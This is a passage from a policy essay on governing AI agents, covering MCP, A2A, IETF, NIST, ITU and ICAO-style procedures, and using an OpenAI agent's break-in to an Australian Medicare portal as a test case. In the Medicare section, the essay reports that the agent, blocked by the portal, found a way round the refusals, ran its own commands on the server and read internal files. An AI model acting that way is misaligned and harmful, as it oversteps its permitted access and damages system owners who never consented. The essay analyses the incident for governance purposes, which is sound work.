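- *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds aviation's incident reporting and information sharing useful as examples. It adds that AI changes too quickly for an audit before release to stay valid for long, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness.
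- *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation certification fails for AI systems because their behaviour does not follow deterministically from their written requirements. It would apply aviation's methods to the governance documents instead.
- *Beyond Training* (2026), on rules for AI models in use, takes aviation reporting as the closest parallel to checking each deployment, but concludes that none of the industries it examines is a full template.
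- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more optimistic and presents ICAO and its maritime counterpart as guides to common standards, liability and the tracing of accidents.

The objection about measurement is the most serious, but it is weaker against a plan that certifies governments than against one that certifies models. ICAO's auditors can establish that a regulator has too few inspectors without examining any aircraft. An AI auditor could likewise check whether a regulator has staff, legal powers and access to the companies. Eventually, though, the regulator has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and AI has no equivalent of the airworthiness annex for that decision. Such a standard would also have to be revised faster than ICAO revises its standards. The threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations was high in 2023, but developers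 have since trained many models beyond it, while airlines had 32 months to prepare for a requirement to report aircraft positions every 15 minutes.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on milestones for the new organisation at a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since then without creating it, and the United States now rejects centralised international control of AI. The EU restricts trade in AI through its AI Act and the United States through limits on exports of advanced chips, but each sets its own terms. A developer that meets the EU's rules may gain nothing in the United States, because neither has promised to recognise the other's approval.

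## The bodies now writing standards for AI agents

Companies have agreed on more than governments have. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all back the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which a competitor designed. Several bodies, including the IETF and the ITU, are also writing standards for agents. Nearly all of this work concerns how an agent connects to other systems or identifies itself.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

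Suppose the hotel in Lisbon wants agents to book directly. It sets up an MCP server, a small program that offers a list of tools, such as one for checking prices and one for holding a room. The booking then goes through four steps:

1. The agent's software asks for the list. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the information the tool needs, such as the dates.
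2. The AI model reads the descriptions and picks a tool.
3. The agent's software sends the request in MCP's format.
4. The hotel's server carries out the request or refuses it, and returns the result.

Without a shared format such as MCP, programmers might have to write 2,000 separate connectors to link ten agents to 200 hotels. With it, they write one for each agent and one for each hotel, 210 in total.

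Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is for agents that deal with each other. If the hotel has its own agent, that agent can use A2A to publish a card describing what it can do. The traveller's agent can then give the hotel's agent a task, answer its questions, follow its progress and collect the result. Shared labels link all the messages about one booking.

Both protocols are coordination rules, and neither limits how many rooms an agent may hold. Under MCP's specification, users must understand and consent to everything an agent does with their data and on their behalf. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that it leaves this to application developers and the users themselves. The principle also protects only the agent's own user. The hotel relies on its own server, which can refuse any request.

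### From an Anthropic project to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI began supporting it across its products in March 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it set up with OpenAI, Google and others. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. A2A joined in August 2026, so the foundation now looks after both main agent protocols.

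Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. That comparison makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it is, because a programmer can write a server in an afternoon, while an early internet host was an expensive machine. The count also doesn't measure how many of these servers are in use.

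This growth makes the protocol harder to change. MCP added a method for authorising agents in March 2025, and it relied on each server's developer to register new agents safely. A study of servers that used authorisation found a flaw in this step in 96.6 percent of them. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing servers would keep working.

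### Who controls MCP

The AAIF sells membership in four tiers (platinum, gold, silver and associate), and its charter allows at most eight platinum members. Those eight have not changed since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none. Only platinum members appoint people to the technical committee.

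For the first three years, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules, new projects or a higher cap on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto, which should last until about the end of 2028.

MCP's maintainers, not the foundation, run its daily work. Two lead maintainers, who hold their positions for life, have ultimate authority over the protocol, and six core maintainers make most of the technical decisions. Anyone may contribute code, but only the lead maintainers may propose changes to MCP's governance, and contributors cannot remove them. One lead maintainer also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and each core maintainer works for one of the eight platinum companies.

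Other projects are organised differently, including two that also belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Project | Who has the last word | How contributors can remove them | Who sits on the foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Two lead maintainers, for life | They cannot | Eight platinum members and one representative of the gold members |
| PyTorch, software for building AI models | A lead maintainer | A large majority of the core maintainers can | Members from every tier and one technical representative |
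| Kubernetes, software for running cloud services | A committee of seven that active contributors elect | By voting them out after two years | Members from every tier, and elected developers |
| IETF | Leaders chosen by a randomly drawn committee, mostly for two years | By petition and recall | It has no member companies |

The foundation behind Kubernetes also reserves an advisory board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. The AAIF has no equivalent. Such a board could give a hotel chain a formal say in MCP, though a small hotel would probably never join.

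According to MCP's own rules, having a small group of core maintainers helps keep the design coherent as the project grows. Bucknall and colleagues consider a second argument for this arrangement, that a few people at the top could push through a security improvement that a larger group would resist. The IETF's dispute over one encryption draft, which lasted about as long as MCP took to reach 70,000 servers, supports both arguments. Developers who dislike the arrangement can also copy MCP's code and start a rival.

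But only the three-year veto has an end date, and the power to change the rest of MCP's governance belongs to the two lead maintainers, who would lose power by changing it. A rival protocol would have trouble finding support because the companies that could back one already back MCP. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products or block features that would help a competitor, though they do not accuse anyone of having done so.

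A dispute in April 2026 shows how this power works. The security company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass a start-up command from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who can alter the file can run any program on the user's computer. One proposed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP treats the settings file as trustworthy, so each application's developers have to protect it. The project then clarified its security policy to reflect that position.

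Anthropic had a reasonable case, since the fix would have stopped all existing servers of this type from starting until their authors did extra work. But the company that designed the protocol also had the most say in deciding who was responsible for the weakness. Concentrated control is easier to defend for a message format, which any developer can test, than for a decision about who should bear a risk, such as a limit on room holds.

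### The IETF meeting in Vienna

The IETF began working on AI agents after MCP had already spread. An informal session at its Montreal meeting in late 2025 drew 125 people in the room and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes a session the IETF held in March 2026 to survey agent projects inside and outside the organisation. Nine engineers, listed in Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), then asked for a meeting to form a working group called agentproto. Eight of them worked for Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, China Mobile or Nokia, none of which is a platinum member of the AAIF.

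They proposed a protocol for long conversations between agents and a framework document explaining how existing standards fit together. In one of their examples, several agents are arranging a business trip when the traveller says to cancel the hotel and keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the hotel's agent quickly, even if a large file is still moving over the same connection, and it must not affect the flight. They argued that current web protocols handle this badly.

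The meeting took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF recorded 368 attendees, although the proposers had expected 200. At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
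| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These figures come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from human notes and chat records.

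People voted three to one for a group with "this charter" but more than three to one against the charter's scope. They probably wanted a group and expected to rewrite the charter. One of the proposers said afterwards that a scope could be correct without being complete. Among the objectors, Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope and suggested waiting until others had shown that agents could safely pass permissions to one another, while Pamela Dingle thought that some topics were missing, including how to revoke a session once it has started.

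The last two answers are the most worrying for the proposers. Of the respondents, 137 offered to write or review documents, but only 42 offered to build anything. The OSI committees of the 1980s had the same shortage of working products.

The proposers also need MCP and A2A to adopt whatever they write, and the chairs acknowledged in their slides that the IETF group could coordinate with those projects but "cannot direct" them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why communities whose protocols already manage conversations at scale would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber noted that the next version of MCP was about to remove sessions, just as the IETF proposed to standardise them. In a sign of cooperation, someone from the MCP project had suggested changes to the charter. One supporter of the proposal saw MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that it needed a common solution.

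### What the draft charter left out

The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" outside the group's scope. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding it entirely. She thought a protocol could carry signals for auditing, so that an application could detect misuse such as fake calls, though she did not expect the protocol to stop deepfakes. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proposers, said in answer to a related question that the OAuth working group should decide how to express what an agent may do. OAuth is the standard that lets one program use somebody's account on another service without the password.

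Naveed Ihsanullah's question bears most directly on the hotel. He noted that sessions end and credentials expire, and that an audit record is of little use if nobody can later say who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a missing piece or assume that somebody else was covering it. Another participant asked whether the framework would help assign legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. A hotel that discovers a week later that an agent cheated it needs to know who was responsible and who is liable. The minutes record no answer to either question.

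Even Bisht's proposal would not have made the protocol a constraint, because audit signals only help someone to detect misuse.

### Whether the IETF formed the group

Soon after the meeting, *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) prematurely reported that the IETF had chartered agentproto "with strong consensus". According to the minutes, the show of hands was not binding and the decision rested with the mailing list. The article itself notes that the charter still needed rewriting before the steering group could review it. The IETF's page for the group had listed it as "Not chartered yet" at the start of July.

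The best later evidence is a charter that the IETF approved for another group on 22 October, which lists agentproto among the groups it will work with. This suggests that the IETF expected agentproto to exist, but it does not show that the steering group had approved it. Agentproto's status after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco remains unclear.

### Finding and recognising agents

The Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) group did receive a charter in October. It will standardise how a program uses an organisation's name to find that organisation's agents, and it will consider building on the domain name system. The traveller's agent could look up the hotel's domain name and learn that the hotel has a booking agent, where to reach it and which protocol it uses.

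The IETF did not adopt DAWN's charter in July, as Hayes (2026) reported in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*. On 31 August Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked the draft because he could not see what its scope ruled out. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. At the July meeting Eric Rescorla, one of the main designers of modern web encryption, had complained that the group would solve the easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). He was right that the group avoids the difficult problems, but a narrow group is more likely to finish. The AI Preferences group took on a harder question and missed its deadlines by months.

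The Agent Name Service, which security researchers proposed in 2025, covers some of what DAWN leaves out. It would give each agent a structured name showing its provider, abilities and version, and tie that name to a digital certificate. Anyone dealing with the agent could check the certificate to confirm which organisation is behind it. GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, has built a service on this idea that links each agent to a domain name its operator controls. An operator with a certificate could still run an agent that holds five hotel rooms, but the hotels would be able to identify the operator.

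A group called the Agent Community organised to apply for a new top-level domain, .agent, as a community domain in ICANN's 2026 round. If several applicants want the same domain, ICANN gives priority to one that proves it represents a defined community. Whoever wins .agent can set conditions for holding a name there.

Of all the naming proposals, .agent comes closest to offering a control point, because its registry could cancel the name of an operator whose agents misbehaved. Cancellation would be a weak threat, though, because agents don't need a .agent name. The operator could move its agents to .com, or let them browse the web without a name, and lose little unless businesses such as hotels refused agents without a .agent name. ICANN could do little to strengthen the registry's conditions, because its Bylaws keep it from regulating the services that use domain names.

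Other groups work on proving who sent an agent. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is designing a cryptographic signature for automated visitors to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A site could use it to tell OpenAI's real crawler from an impostor using its name, which was not possible from the server logs at Duke. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, hosts a group on how agents find, identify and work with each other, according to W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group*. W3C community groups can publish reports but cannot issue official standards.

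At the IETF's November meeting, a session called AUDIT discussed how to trace what an agent did and on whose authority. Afterwards, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. An agent that works only for one traveller and carries the same identifier everywhere would show every website where she has been. At the Vienna meeting, one participant had suggested sharing an agent's purpose, and evidence that it could be trusted, without always revealing who sent it. A hotel needs a way to reach the responsible person when something goes wrong, but it need not know who she is every time she asks for a price.

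### NIST and the ITU

The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with the stated aims of trusted adoption and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Bucknall and colleagues list two early products, a call for comments on agent security and a concept paper on identity and authorisation. The concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Most respondents preferred extending existing standards to starting again.

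NIST is first looking for basic requirements for telling agents apart from people and establishing who authorised them. It also wants to apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, and has noted that people hand their own passwords to agents. These limits on what an agent can do would protect the principal. They would not stop an agent from holding five hotel rooms if the traveller had authorised it to.

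NIST's standards are mostly voluntary for private companies, but they carry weight through federal purchasing, as with ML-KEM.

The ITU has also begun writing standards for agents and now has a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris. Unlike the ITU's regular standards work, the group is open to anyone with a free ITU account. Focus groups prepare material for the ITU's regular study groups and do not adopt Recommendations, so any standard will probably take some time.

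The World Bank is working with the ITU because governments have started to let agents use public services. Ukraine's Diia.AI, for example, lets people request an income certificate in a chat. In November a World Bank specialist, Marie Eichholtzer, rated how well current systems answer the questions a government service should ask before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives her ratings:

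| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | To be built |

Eichholtzer wants each grant of authority to record who gave it, who may use it, which acts it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent may pass it on. A hotel could also use such a record to show that a traveller's agent had authority to book and that the contract therefore binds the traveller. But the ITU's work, like NIST's, concerns whether the agent had its principal's permission.

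### Limits that a business sets

In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, which lets both customers and businesses set limits on agents. Customers decide whether their agents may only read their accounts or also make changes, and businesses decide what agents may do on their systems, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. An agent can start as a guest, for example to ask whether a room is free. The partners are also considering permissions that would let customers and businesses limit specific actions.

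A hotel could use such a permission to protect itself by limiting each customer to one unpaid hold, and its own software could enforce the limit. The agent could still hold a room at each of four other hotels, because each hotel would see a customer with a single hold.

Poppy has strong backing for a new protocol, with OpenAI, Visa and 33 others signed up as design partners, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. The partners had not yet published version 0.1 of the specification when they announced the protocol. PYMNTS also found that only 23 percent of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic. Agents often sign in as the customer and click through pages designed for people, and limits a business sets under Poppy would not apply to those agents.

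## One rule for agents taken through each procedure

An agent rulebook would probably contain some version of this rule: "An agent must not enter a computer system without its owner's permission, and its operator must promptly report when one has." Few governments or companies would openly oppose it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without permission, and the system's owner heard nothing for 12 weeks. The incident is a good test of what each of the four procedures could have achieved.

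### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server through the public page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

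OpenAI was the agent's principal. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was a non-principal and did not know that an agent had broken in. On 23 November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the dates:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
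|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in UTC) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

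Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in a few days later. He said the portal had been rejecting the agent's requests and that the agent had "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. This is the hardest part of the case for any rulebook, because the victim could not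 complain about a break-in it had not noticed.

If "promptly" meant within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. But that deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in. The company started looking only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The search covered billions of agent runs, and by October it was costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of incidents so far.

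Monitoring agents while they run works much faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model in training misuses the internet, which allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. The rule therefore needs a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. Otherwise, an operator that never checks its records will have nothing to report, and a reporting deadline gives it a reason not to check.

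The text also leaves open who should receive the report. OpenAI's email reached the agency's technical staff, who needed five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days after that. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The owner of a breached system can have its own reasons for silence, so the rule should also specify when the public is told.

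"Permission" is also hard to define. Anyone could use the Medicare portal, so the agent's visit was allowed until it bypassed the refusals. A workable definition would forbid agents from getting around a block or a login but allow ordinary use of public pages. An agent could then hold five rooms through a hotel's public booking page without breaking any part of this rule.

Some laws already set deadlines for reporting. California, where OpenAI is based, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for AI developers gives its signatories as little as two days to report the worst incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither arrangement would have required a report to the Australian government. OpenAI has complained that the industry does "not yet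 have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

None of the four bodies has considered the rule, so how each would handle it has to be inferred from how it has handled other rules.

### A permission signal from the IETF

At the IETF, engineers from agent developers and security companies would probably write the first draft. They would turn "permission" into a machine-readable signal, such as a file listing which parts of a system agents may use and which need a credential. They would almost certainly leave out any duty to obey the signal, as the draft charter for agent communication left out agents' behaviour.

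They could also standardise incident reports. An RFC from 2022 defines security.txt, a file that tells people where to report security flaws in a website. A similar format for agent incidents could record what the agent did, when, and whom to call.

The work would take two or three years, judging by the draft on ML-KEM encryption and the unfinished one on AI preferences. Engineers could delay it by raising an objection that nobody answered. Governments would have no formal veto, and any developer could ignore the result.

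A clearer signal would not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because the portal had already refused the agent. A standard report might have shortened the five days between OpenAI's email and the portal's shutdown, but it would not have made OpenAI write sooner.

### A contract term from ICANN

A GNSO working group could draft a clause for everyone who registers a domain name for an agent. The holder would promise that its agents will not enter systems without permission and that it will report any that do. A private panel would hear complaints, as private panels now do for trademarks, and could cancel the name.

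Registries and registrars, who would have to enforce the clause, could vote it down in the council. The limits in ICANN's Bylaws are a bigger obstacle, because the clause covers what agents do rather than names. Since 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act against names used for phishing or malware, but in those cases the name is part of the attack. The company that wins .agent could more easily impose the clause on its own customers. A policy for all generic domains might take from six months, as the trademark policy did, to more than seven years, as the registration data policy did.

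The clause would have made no difference in June. An agent needs a numeric address to send requests to a server, but it doesn't need a domain name. If the clause had covered openai.com, ICANN would have had to threaten service for every OpenAI user over one test run, and it would probably have hesitated for the same reasons it refused to remove .ru. Services Australia could not have filed a complaint before it knew about the break-in.

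### A Recommendation or a treaty from the ITU

The ITU's focus group on AI agents could prepare material for a Recommendation, which a study group would then write. Any member state could block the text because it involves regulation, and the United States would probably do so. Even if nobody objected, the work would probably take at least two years, and the Recommendation would still be voluntary.

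A treaty would take longer. Governments would first have to agree to hold a conference, and their next chance to call one at the ITU's highest level is in 2030. Any state could then refuse to sign, as the United States and Australia did in Dubai in 2012. A treaty without the United States would not bind the government best placed to give OpenAI orders. Even if the United States joined, Australia could complain only after finding out about a violation, and the United States might do as little as it did about the Starlink terminals in Iran.

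A UN body could usefully keep a register of incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which proposes a framework centred on the UN, cites data from the OECD's incident monitor in which AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. That monitor relies on news reports, so it cannot include a break-in that the operator keeps quiet about. A register based on operators' own reports would have the same gap until a law required them to report.

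### A standard on ICAO's model

An ICAO for AI would send the draft to a specialist panel, then to member states for comment, and then to a council vote. ICAO adopted its aircraft-tracking standard 20 months after flight MH370 disappeared, and the standard became applicable 56 months after the disappearance. On the same schedule, a standard prompted by the Medicare break-in would pass in February 2028 and apply from February 2031.

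Each state would then have to write the rule into its law and appoint a regulator to inspect developers. The United States might give notice that its law differs, for example by allowing companies 30 days to report or not requiring reports at all. Auditors would check the regulators, and other states could refuse products from countries that failed these checks.

Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the state where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident holds the inquiry, and the state that registered the aircraft may send observers. A similar rule for agents would have put Australia in charge of investigating the break-in, given it a claim on OpenAI's records, and let the United States send an observer. Instead, in September, Services Australia had to check OpenAI's account against the portal's own logs.

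Auditors who examine governments would not have found one bad run among billions. But an American law with a three-day deadline would probably have led to a report in mid-August, and a duty to monitor, with inspectors checking that the alarms worked, might have led to one in June. Of the four procedures, only this one would have had a good chance of getting the break-in reported much sooner, and only if the United States had adopted the standard.

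### Australia legislates alone

Australia is moving ahead without an international rule. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies and announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". The government expects to introduce a bill in parliament early in 2027 but has not said when the duties will start, according to dpa's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

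The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. The government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and departments should explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that report early. This protection could matter more than the size of the penalties, because a company that expects punishment for every report has good reason to keep its investigation vague. But it would need limits, or companies could use early reporting to excuse careless testing.

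Australia can enforce a national law against OpenAI because the company does business there. Enforcing it against a developer with no customers, staff or money in the country would be much harder. Countries that legislate separately may also choose different deadlines and definitions of an incident.

### The procedures compared

The times below come from cases each body has already handled.

| Procedure | Who writes the rule | What it binds | Control point | How a state can refuse | Time taken |
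|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF standard | Engineers; anyone may join | Nobody, until people use it | None | Ignore it or pass a contrary law | Over two and a half years for the ML-KEM draft |
| ICANN policy | Working groups, then a council and the board | Registries, registrars and holders of names | The root zone | Give orders to ICANN or companies on its territory | Six months (trademarks) to over seven years (registration data) |
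| ITU Recommendation | Member states and companies | Nobody, unless a state makes it law | None | Object before approval, or ignore it | About four weeks to approve a finished routine text; drafting is extra |
| ITU treaty | Member states | States that accept it | The master register for radio; none for telephone traffic | Decline to join | Three or four years between radio conferences; 24 years between the two telecommunication treaties |
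| ICAO standard | Specialist panels, then the Council | States, which regulate their airlines | Foreign airspace and airports | Notify a difference | 20 months to adopt aircraft tracking, 56 until it applied |

The agent rule would need its own control point, because an agent doesn't need a domain name, an entry in the radio register or a landing slot to break into a server.

### What an agent cannot do without

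Every agent needs a model, and a few companies supply the most capable models. A model provider can read the requests it receives, spot an agent that is attacking a server, and close the customer's account. That makes providers the strongest candidate to enforce a rule on agents that other people run. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it would have had to cut off its own test. An operator can also avoid providers by running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for download.

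Agents also need computers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. They know who pays for each machine and can switch it off. But they do not normally look at what their customers' programs do, and a duty to look would make them monitor all their customers. Many agents also run outside these companies' clouds. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes how users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, run it on many kinds of hardware with no central operator. It cites a count of more than 135,000 copies in 82 countries that were exposed to the internet.

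Payment networks have the best record of enforcing private rules worldwide. Since 2004 the large card companies have made shops follow a common security standard through contracts with the shops' banks, and a shop that refuses can be barred from taking cards. The card companies could set similar terms for agents that spend money. Those terms would cover the traveller's agent in Lisbon, which needs a card to book a room, but not the Medicare agent, which bought nothing. Agents can also pay without cards, for example through x402, which lets them make very small payments to each other over blockchains. Ruan lists Visa, Google and Amazon's cloud business among x402's backers.

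Ruan looked for governing institutions around OpenClaw and these newer protocols and found technical infrastructure but "almost no active governance". OpenClaw had at most 19 percent of the 64 functions on Ruan's checklist. That percentage is a rough guide, because the checklist comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of societies. Still, it is hard to name anyone who could remove a misbehaving OpenClaw agent from the internet.

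Identity credentials are the remaining candidate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would link an agent's actions to a person or company, certify facts about the agent, and help people report incidents or undo what an agent did. A website could refuse agents without a credential, and the issuer could revoke the credential of an operator that broke the rules.

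This has worked on the web, where browser makers decide which website certificates to accept. In 2011 a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, discovered that hackers had broken in but didn't disclose it. Weeks later someone in Iran noticed a false certificate for Google, and the browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates. The company was bankrupt within a month. The browser makers could punish an issuer for failing to report because almost every website needs a certificate and there are only a handful of browser makers.

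Agents have no such gatekeepers yet. A public statistics portal also has to admit anonymous visitors, and an agent that exploits a flaw bypasses any entry check. A credential would help more with tracing agents than with keeping them out. If OpenAI had sent all its test agents' traffic through a gateway that signed each request, the agent could not have removed the signature. The portal's logs for 19 June would then have shown that the requests came from OpenAI, but someone at Services Australia would still have had to read them.

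Each candidate therefore covers only some agents. Model providers and credentials look the most useful for this rule, and payment networks would be better suited to rules about bookings and purchases.

### A combination of the four

The cases suggest giving each kind of work to the sort of body that has done it well. The arrangement below is an inference from their records, although its last two steps resemble Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries:

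1. Engineers write the formats in open groups, including the signature on an agent's requests, the permission signal and the incident report. The IETF has already started on the signature.
2. A few willing governments agree on a short standard for conduct, with a definition of permission, a duty to monitor and a deadline for reports. Each puts it into national law. States that join later are bound by default, and any state that departs from the standard has to tell the others how.
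3. Participating states admit a developer's products only if its home country enforces the standard or the developer accepts inspection by another participating state.

The first two steps could run at the same time, so a small group might have a working rule within two or three years. The choice in the third step matters because the United States may stay out. If it does, OpenAI could accept inspection in Australia, for example, and keep access to every participating market. A duty to monitor would have given the company a reason to install its alarm before the Medicare test, and is the part of the arrangement most likely to have shortened the 54 days.

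The main weakness is the third step, which depends on governments being willing to refuse products that their own citizens use. An aviation regulator that bans an unsafe airline can expect other airlines to take over the route, but a government that banned a leading AI developer would deprive its own businesses and researchers of that developer's products and might lose investment. Australia wants American AI companies to spend money on research there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Even after a break-in that the prime minister called completely unacceptable, Marles argued for engaging with the companies, and the government did not restrict OpenAI's products.

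A ban also wouldn't keep the agents out. A foreign airline that loses permission to land stops arriving, but an agent running in California could still reach an Australian server the day after Australia banned all its developer's products. The threat of a ban works on companies that want Australian customers. For other companies, Australia would depend on their home governments or on better security for its own servers.

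## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

In 2025, Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP and later chaired ICANN, and Mallik Tatipamula of the network company Ericsson called for an "IETF for AI". In their Communications of the ACM article *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, they credit the internet's success largely to simple protocols, open standards and the fact that no company or government owns TCP/IP. They also want neutral registries for the identifiers of AI models and agents, like those for domain names and internet addresses.

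Some of this now exists, since the IETF has begun work on agents and a foundation looks after the main agent protocols. But the seven lessons Cerf and Tatipamula draw from the internet are mostly about getting systems to connect, grow and survive failures. An agent could follow all seven and still hold five hotel rooms for one traveller.

In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok doubts that the internet is a good model. He argues that ICANN's system developed around an unusual resource, a single list of names that also brings in the money to govern it. AI has no such list. Mok writes that the internet's founders wanted "one world, one Internet", and he asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would prefer several competing AI systems, ideally including one of their own.

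This is a good argument against a single authority over AI models, but it is weaker for agents. Nobody needs all agents to run on one model, but the owner of the hotel in Lisbon would still like every agent that visits her website to follow the same rules.

In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) want to bring together internet governance, which deals with infrastructure and standards, and AI governance, which deals with how companies train models and whether the models are safe. Agents belong to both fields. They propose that the separate standards for agent identity and permissions follow one principle: anyone can check who authorised an agent and what it may do, and the person who gave the authority can withdraw it. This would help the hotel find the traveller but would set no limit on holds.

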